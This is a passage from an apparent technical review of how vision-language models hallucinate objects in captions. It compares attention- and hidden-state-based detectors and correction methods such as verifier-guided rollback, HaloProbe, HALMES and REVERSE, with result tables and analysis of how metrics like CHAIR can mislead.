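Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and may cite a box or crop of the image as evidence. The experiments above provide little evidence about this behavior. Chen and colleagues limited captions to 512 tokens, and the VLM answers in SHROOM-Visions had the same limit. SpanCalib-VLM's tagger reads at most 512 tokens of question and answer together, so it cannot detect errors beyond that point.

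Attention scores are likely to be harder to use in long outputs. In the previous section's example, the image received 50% of one head's attention after 10 generated tokens. With the same attention scores, its share would fall to 1.6% after 3,000 tokens. The reasoning also becomes part of the generated prefix, so if the model writes early on that there is a red toothbrush, its final answer may depend on that sentence and only indirectly on the photograph.

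An accurate box doesn't show that the model used that region, because the model could generate the answer first and then a box to match it. Masking the cited region, with a sham mask as a control, could test this. If the answer stays the same, the region wasn't necessary, though another part of the image may have provided the same evidence.

Unlike a box, a crop that the system feeds back to the model as a new image can show the model details that it missed before. To test whether the model uses the crop, one could replace it with a crop from another part of the photograph and keep the earlier reasoning the same. If the model still reports a red toothbrush, it probably relied on the full image or on what it had already written.

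### What can outsiders test on closed models?

Outsiders can't calculate SVAR, GLSim or the Intrinsic Grounding Signature from a closed model's own signals, because they don't have access to its attention weights and hidden states. But the detectors in SHROOM-Visions need only the image, the question and the answer, so they would work on any model's output.

Outsiders can also give the closed model's answer to an open model and use the open model's hidden states to check it, much as Chen and colleagues did when they exchanged captions between models. One SHROOM-Visions team, caml, trained classifiers on the hidden states of an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B and reached a correlation of 0.425 in English, higher than SpanCalib-VLM's. Such a detector can estimate whether a claim is true, but it can't show whether the closed model used the image to make that claim.

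Changing the image gives more direct evidence about that. Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from leading models, and outsiders could likewise apply the masking test, with a sham control, to captions. Suppose a closed model mentions a toothbrush in 18 of 20 sampled captions, in 17 of 20 when a mask covers the toothbrush, and in 18 of 20 when the mask is elsewhere. The toothbrush then seems to contribute little to the mention. However, 20 captions per version would show only large effects. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 70% would require about 60 per version.

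This test is less precise than the same test on an open model. If the interface doesn't let outsiders fix the caption up to the noun, each sample has a different prefix, and masking the object may change what the model writes long before it reaches the word "toothbrush". The result then describes the object's effect on the whole caption rather than on the choice of one word.

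## Does a better grounding signal lead to better correction?

A detector's AUROC measures how well it ranks object mentions by risk, but people who use captions want fewer false objects in them. Several teams have tested whether detectors help with this by using them to trigger corrections and counting the false objects before and after. The result depends on the signal, but also on the threshold and on what the system does with a flagged word.

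### Rewriting one object at a time

Yang and colleagues correct captions with verifier-guided decoding, which uses their Intrinsic Grounding Signature to score each object. Suppose LLaVA has written "next to the sink is a red toothbrush" about a bathroom without a toothbrush. The method then works as follows:

1. A noun recogniser finds the complete name, and the trained classifier calculates its risk.
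2. If the risk is no higher than the threshold, the model carries on writing.
3. If the risk is higher, the method goes back to the cached state just after "red".
4. It blocks "toothbrush" and its synonyms by masking their logits.
5. The model continues with the most probable word that remains. The method checks new object names in the same way, with at most 40 rollbacks.

The researchers choose the threshold on separate labelled captions. The milder setting accepts 90% of the mentions of objects that are in the image, and the stricter one accepts 70%. The table gives results on AMBER, including coverage, which is the share of annotated objects mentioned.

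| Model | Setting | False mentions (CHAIR, %) | Coverage (%) | Descriptions with a false object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No correction | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| | Milder | 4.4 | 50.8 | 19.1 |
| | Stricter | 2.8 | 38.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | No correction | 7.4 | 68.4 | 44.3 |
| | Milder | 1.9 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| | Stricter | 1.8 | 40.4 | 6.5 |
| Shikra-7B | No correction | 11.4 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
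| | Milder | 4.3 | 47.4 | 17.6 |
| | Stricter | 3.4 | 37.3 | 10.9 |

On LLaVA, the milder setting removes nearly half of the false mentions with almost no loss of coverage. The loss is smaller than one might expect from a threshold that flags 10% of the real objects, probably because the rewritten text sometimes names other real objects.

The stricter setting loses many more real objects for each false mention it removes. For every 100 annotated objects, LLaVA's descriptions contain roughly 4.3 false mentions without correction, 2.3 at the milder setting and 1.1 at the stricter one. Moving from the milder to the stricter setting removes about 1.2 false mentions but loses 12.6 real objects, or about ten for each false mention removed. These figures are approximate because AMBER averages its scores over descriptions.

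Even at the milder setting, Qwen2-VL loses about three real objects for each false mention removed. Its coverage falls by 19%, although the threshold was meant to accept 90% of real mentions. The threshold may not transfer well from the calibration captions to AMBER, which has different photographs and prompts.

Yang and colleagues also tested LLaVA's verifier on 4,500 images from NoCaps, another captioning dataset, without refitting it or changing the threshold. They checked the captions against Open Images labels that record which objects are verified absent. The share of captions that named such an object fell from 8.9% to 7.9% at the milder setting. The drop is statistically clear but much smaller than on AMBER, perhaps because these captions averaged only 12 words and false objects tend to appear late in a caption. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell slightly from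 103.9 to 101.6. At the stricter setting, false objects appeared in 5.0% of captions and CIDEr fell to 86.4.

At the milder setting, the method changed only 661 of the 4,500 captions. In a separate timing comparison, it took 2.73 seconds per caption, 1.61 times as long as ordinary greedy decoding (1.69 seconds).

### How much does the trigger matter?

The most direct evidence on the value of the signal comes from an ablation by Yang and colleagues, using LLaVA on AMBER. They kept the rollback procedure the same and changed only the classifier. The first three versions of the classifier differ in their inputs. The last uses all the inputs but replaces the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty. Each version used a threshold meant to accept 90% of real mentions.

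| Trigger | Detector's AUROC | False mentions (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 7.8 | 51.0 |
| Confidence only | 0.702 | 8.5 | 51.3 |
| Confidence and sink attention | 0.887 | 6.3 | 47.7 |
| Confidence, sink and image attention | 0.892 | 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Same inputs, L1 penalty | 0.935 | 4.4 | 50.8 |

Correction made the captions worse when confidence triggered it. Each improvement to the detector then reduced false mentions, so the signal matters. But the reductions were not proportional to the gains in AUROC. Adding image attention raised the AUROC by 0.005 and lowered CHAIR by 1.6 points. Changing the penalty raised the AUROC by 0.043 but lowered CHAIR by 0.3 points, though it also recovered most of the lost coverage. AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds, while correction uses only one.

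#### The cost of false alarms

Suppose captions contain 1,000 object mentions, of which 154 are false, as in LLaVA's captions of MSCOCO photographs. A threshold that accepts 90% of the 846 real mentions still flags about 85 of them. If the detector catches 80% of the false mentions, it flags 123 correctly, so 59% of its flags are right. The 80% is an assumption, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.935 and normally distributed scores would catch about the same share. By the same calculation, the confidence trigger catches about 46 false mentions, and only 35% of its flags are right.

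Now suppose the model replaces each flagged name with another object name, and that 40% of the new names are false.

| Trigger | False mentions before | Removed | Added by rewriting | False mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 154 | 46 | 52 | 160 |
| Full signature | 154 | 123 | 83 | 114 |

The same correction procedure can therefore help with one trigger and do harm with another. It reduces false mentions only if the new names are false less often than the flagged names.

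This may also explain why correction removes fewer errors than the detection results would suggest. Deleting the 208 names flagged by the full signature would leave only 3.9% of the remaining mentions false. In the MSCOCO experiment, correction at the milder setting lowered the rate from 15.4% to 9.7%. Either the verifier caught fewer than 80% of the false objects during generation, or the rewriting introduced new ones.

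### Choosing between captions or deleting objects

*HaloProbe* corrects captions without blocking words. Its detector has the same AUROC as the signature on LLaVA-1.5-7B (93.5), so comparing the two suggests how much the results depend on the method of correction.

In one version, the model writes five random continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and the detector counts the objects in each that it considers false or correct. The method keeps the continuation with the lowest score and repeats the process from there. Leaving out small terms that use the detector's confidence to break ties, the score is

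$$S = n_{\text{false}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{correct}}$$

Lower scores are better, so a continuation with one correct object and no false ones (−0.1) beats a continuation with three correct objects and one false one (0.7). A continuation would need more than ten extra correct objects to make up for a single false object. If all five continuations mention a toothbrush, the toothbrush stays in the caption.

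In the other version, the detector marks the false objects in a finished caption, and GPT-5 deletes them without seeing the photograph. GPT-5 is instructed not to add objects, so deletion should avoid false replacements.

The table gives the share of captions with a false object on 500 MSCOCO photographs.

| Model | Ordinary beam search | Guided search | Greedy decoding | Greedy decoding with deletion |
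|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.0 | 25.2 | 51.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8 | 15.6 | 24.8 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 16.6 |

On LLaVA, verifier-guided decoding reduced this share from 50.0% to 34.8% at its milder setting and to 13.4% at its stricter one. So two detectors with the same AUROC can lead to very different error rates, although the thresholds and photographs also differed.

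In *HaloProbe*, deletion lowered the share of false mentions in LLaVA's greedy captions from 15.2% to 5.2%, while F1 went from 75.1 to 75.2. If precision is one minus the share of false mentions, coverage fell from about 67% to 62%. The researchers take the nearly unchanged F1 scores as a sign that the captions remain useful, but F1 can stay the same if precision rises while coverage falls.

GPT-5 may also account for some of the improvement. In the detection test, 92.5% of the mentions that the detector accepted were correct, so deleting only the flagged ones should leave about 7.5% false, not 5.2%. The gap could come from differences between the test sets, but GPT-5 may also have deleted more than it should. In one published example, it removed "and ensuring public safety" from a sentence about a police officer, although those words name no object.

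#### When the better detector corrects less well

The researchers also removed parts of the detector. The table shows how this affected detection and correction, with correction again measured by the share of LLaVA's captions that contain a false object.

| Version | Detector's AUROC | Guided search | Greedy decoding with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 93.5 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| Without attention from individual heads | 82.8 | 26.4 | 20.0 |
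| Without position and repetition | 92.1 | 29.2 | 37.4 |

Removing attention hurts detection far more than removing position and repetition does, but it hurts correction less. For deletion, the likely reason is how many objects each version flags. In the detection test, the version without attention was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for calling every object correct. At that accuracy, it must flag about as many real objects as false ones. Deleting every flagged object lowers CHAIR but also removes a lot of correct content, and the ablation doesn't report coverage.

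Removing attention from the guided search raised the share by only 1.2 points, while ordinary beam search was nearly 27 points worse than the full method. So most of the improvement doesn't require attention, the signal that best distinguishes real from false objects. The remaining inputs are position, repetition and the output scores. A search that penalises false objects may also favour continuations that name fewer objects. A correction method can therefore lower CHAIR substantially without using much evidence about the image.

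### Correcting only when the risk is high

Hu and colleagues use their early warnings to decide when to apply contrastive decoding. This technique runs the model a second time with a distorted image or prompt and favours words that depend on the original input. If $z$ is a word's logit with the original input and $z'$ its logit with the distorted one, the adjusted logit is

$$(1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z'$$

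With $\alpha = 1$, a "toothbrush" that scores 5.0 with the photograph and 4.5 with the distorted version gets an adjusted score of 5.5. A "cup" that scores 4.8 and 2.0 gets 7.6 and overtakes it. But the adjustment also penalises real objects that the text makes likely, such as the ball after "she swings her racket at a tennis". This is a good reason not to use it at every step.

The HALMES method turns the adjustment on when the estimated risk stays above one threshold and off when it stays below a lower one. The table shows the share of responses that mention an object that isn't in the image, averaged over five kinds of contrastive decoding.

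| Test | Ordinary sampling | Contrastive decoding at every step | Contrastive decoding triggered by HALMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSCOCO | 33.6 | 35.7 | 30.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MSCOCO | 43.2 | 41.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 35.6 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, AMBER | 34.3 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Selective use is better in three of the four tests. For Qwen3-VL on AMBER, it leaves more descriptions with a false object than no correction does, although the share of false mentions falls from 8.8% to 7.9%. On Qwen3.5-9B, which has a different attention design, selective use reduces the share of MSCOCO captions with a false object from 27.7% to 24.7% on average.

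To test whether the timing matters, Hu and colleagues compared HALMES with two other triggers, one random and one that followed a regular cycle. Both switched the adjustment on for 70% of the steps, about as often as HALMES does. On 100 photographs, false objects appeared in 36.9% of the captions with the random trigger, 36.5% with the cycle and 32.4% with HALMES. The warnings therefore seem to contain useful information about when to intervene. But neither control accounts for the fact that false objects tend to appear late in a caption. A comparison with a trigger that switches on after a fixed number of words would show whether HALMES does more than track position in the caption.

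False alarms are harmful here too. When the researchers allowed the detector to flag 5%, 10% or 15% of normal segments, the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object was 31%, 46% and 49%, respectively. These results cover one model and one kind of contrastive decoding, on a subset set aside for choosing the thresholds.

### Training the model to mark its own errors

The methods above leave the VLM's weights unchanged. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces REVERSE, which instead trains the model to mark doubtful phrases. It adds three special tokens to the vocabulary, for the start of a phrase, the end of a confident phrase and the end of an unconfident one. The 1.3 million training samples include correct answers and altered, false ones. The training loss skips the words inside false phrases, so the model learns to mark these phrases without learning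 to write them.

If the probability of the "unconfident" marker exceeds 0.003 during generation, the model goes back to the end of the last confident phrase and tries again with more random sampling. It also receives a hint in the prompt about which phrases may be wrong. After ten failed attempts it goes back to the last sentence boundary, and after 50 attempts in total it gives up and warns the user.

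REVERSE doesn't block words, because blocking every word in a rejected phrase would often rule out harmless ones such as "a" and "the". Verifier-guided decoding reduces this problem by blocking only object names. But if it rejects a correct name by mistake, the model has to write something else, whereas REVERSE can write the same name again and accept it.

On AMBER, REVERSE lowered LLaVA's CHAIR from 7.8 to 6.0 and raised coverage from 51.0 to 52.2. With a threshold ten times lower, CHAIR fell to 4.0, but coverage fell to 26.9. Verifier-guided decoding achieved a better trade-off at both high and low coverage, with a CHAIR of 4.4 at a coverage of 50.8 and 2.8 at 38.2.

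Training alone reduced CHAIR to 7.2. Resampling reduced it further to 6.0, which accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction. Adding the hint left CHAIR at 6.0 but raised coverage from 51.0 to 52.2.

REVERSE's trigger is an output probability, so output probabilities can be useful for correction if the model has learned to produce one for this purpose. The trigger isn't very selective, however. Wu and colleagues found that it fired in 63% of AMBER descriptions, while only about 36% of the trained model's descriptions contained a false object before resampling. At least two fifths of the flagged descriptions therefore contained no false object. Among the descriptions it didn't flag, 5.1% of object mentions were still false, compared with 7.2% overall. Wu and colleagues also report that resampling never replaced a correct object with a false one, which would make these false alarms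 less harmful than in the earlier example with forced replacements.

### What does a lower error rate show?

A lower CHAIR score means that the captions mention fewer false objects from the 80 categories CHAIR covers. If the method blocks "toothbrush", the model might write "next to the sink is a red soap dispenser" instead. That may be just as false, but the score improves because soap dispensers aren't in those categories. The model might also write "a red object", which is safer but less useful.

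There are signs that this happens at strict settings. When Yang and colleagues moved from their milder to their stricter setting, LLaVA's coverage on AMBER fell by a quarter, while its MSCOCO captions grew from 101.8 to 104.5 words. On NoCaps, the captions also became slightly longer, but the share that mentioned an object that could be checked against the Open Images labels fell from 82% to 68%. The model evidently filled the space with content that the labels don't cover, though it isn't clear from the scores whether that content was vague, false or a correct description of other things.

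CHAIR also doesn't measure damage to the writing. *HaloProbe* found that changing LLaVA's attention weights directly increased the average length of the longest repeated passage in a caption from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. One caption repeated "rice and rice pilaf" over and over, which is useless as a description but adds no false object to the count.

Successful correction also does not show that the remaining mentions are grounded, because the detectors learn from labels that count lucky guesses as correct. Suppose 20% of the correct mentions are lucky guesses. Removing false mentions could lower the error rate from 15% to 10% and still leave 20% of the correct mentions without support from the object itself.
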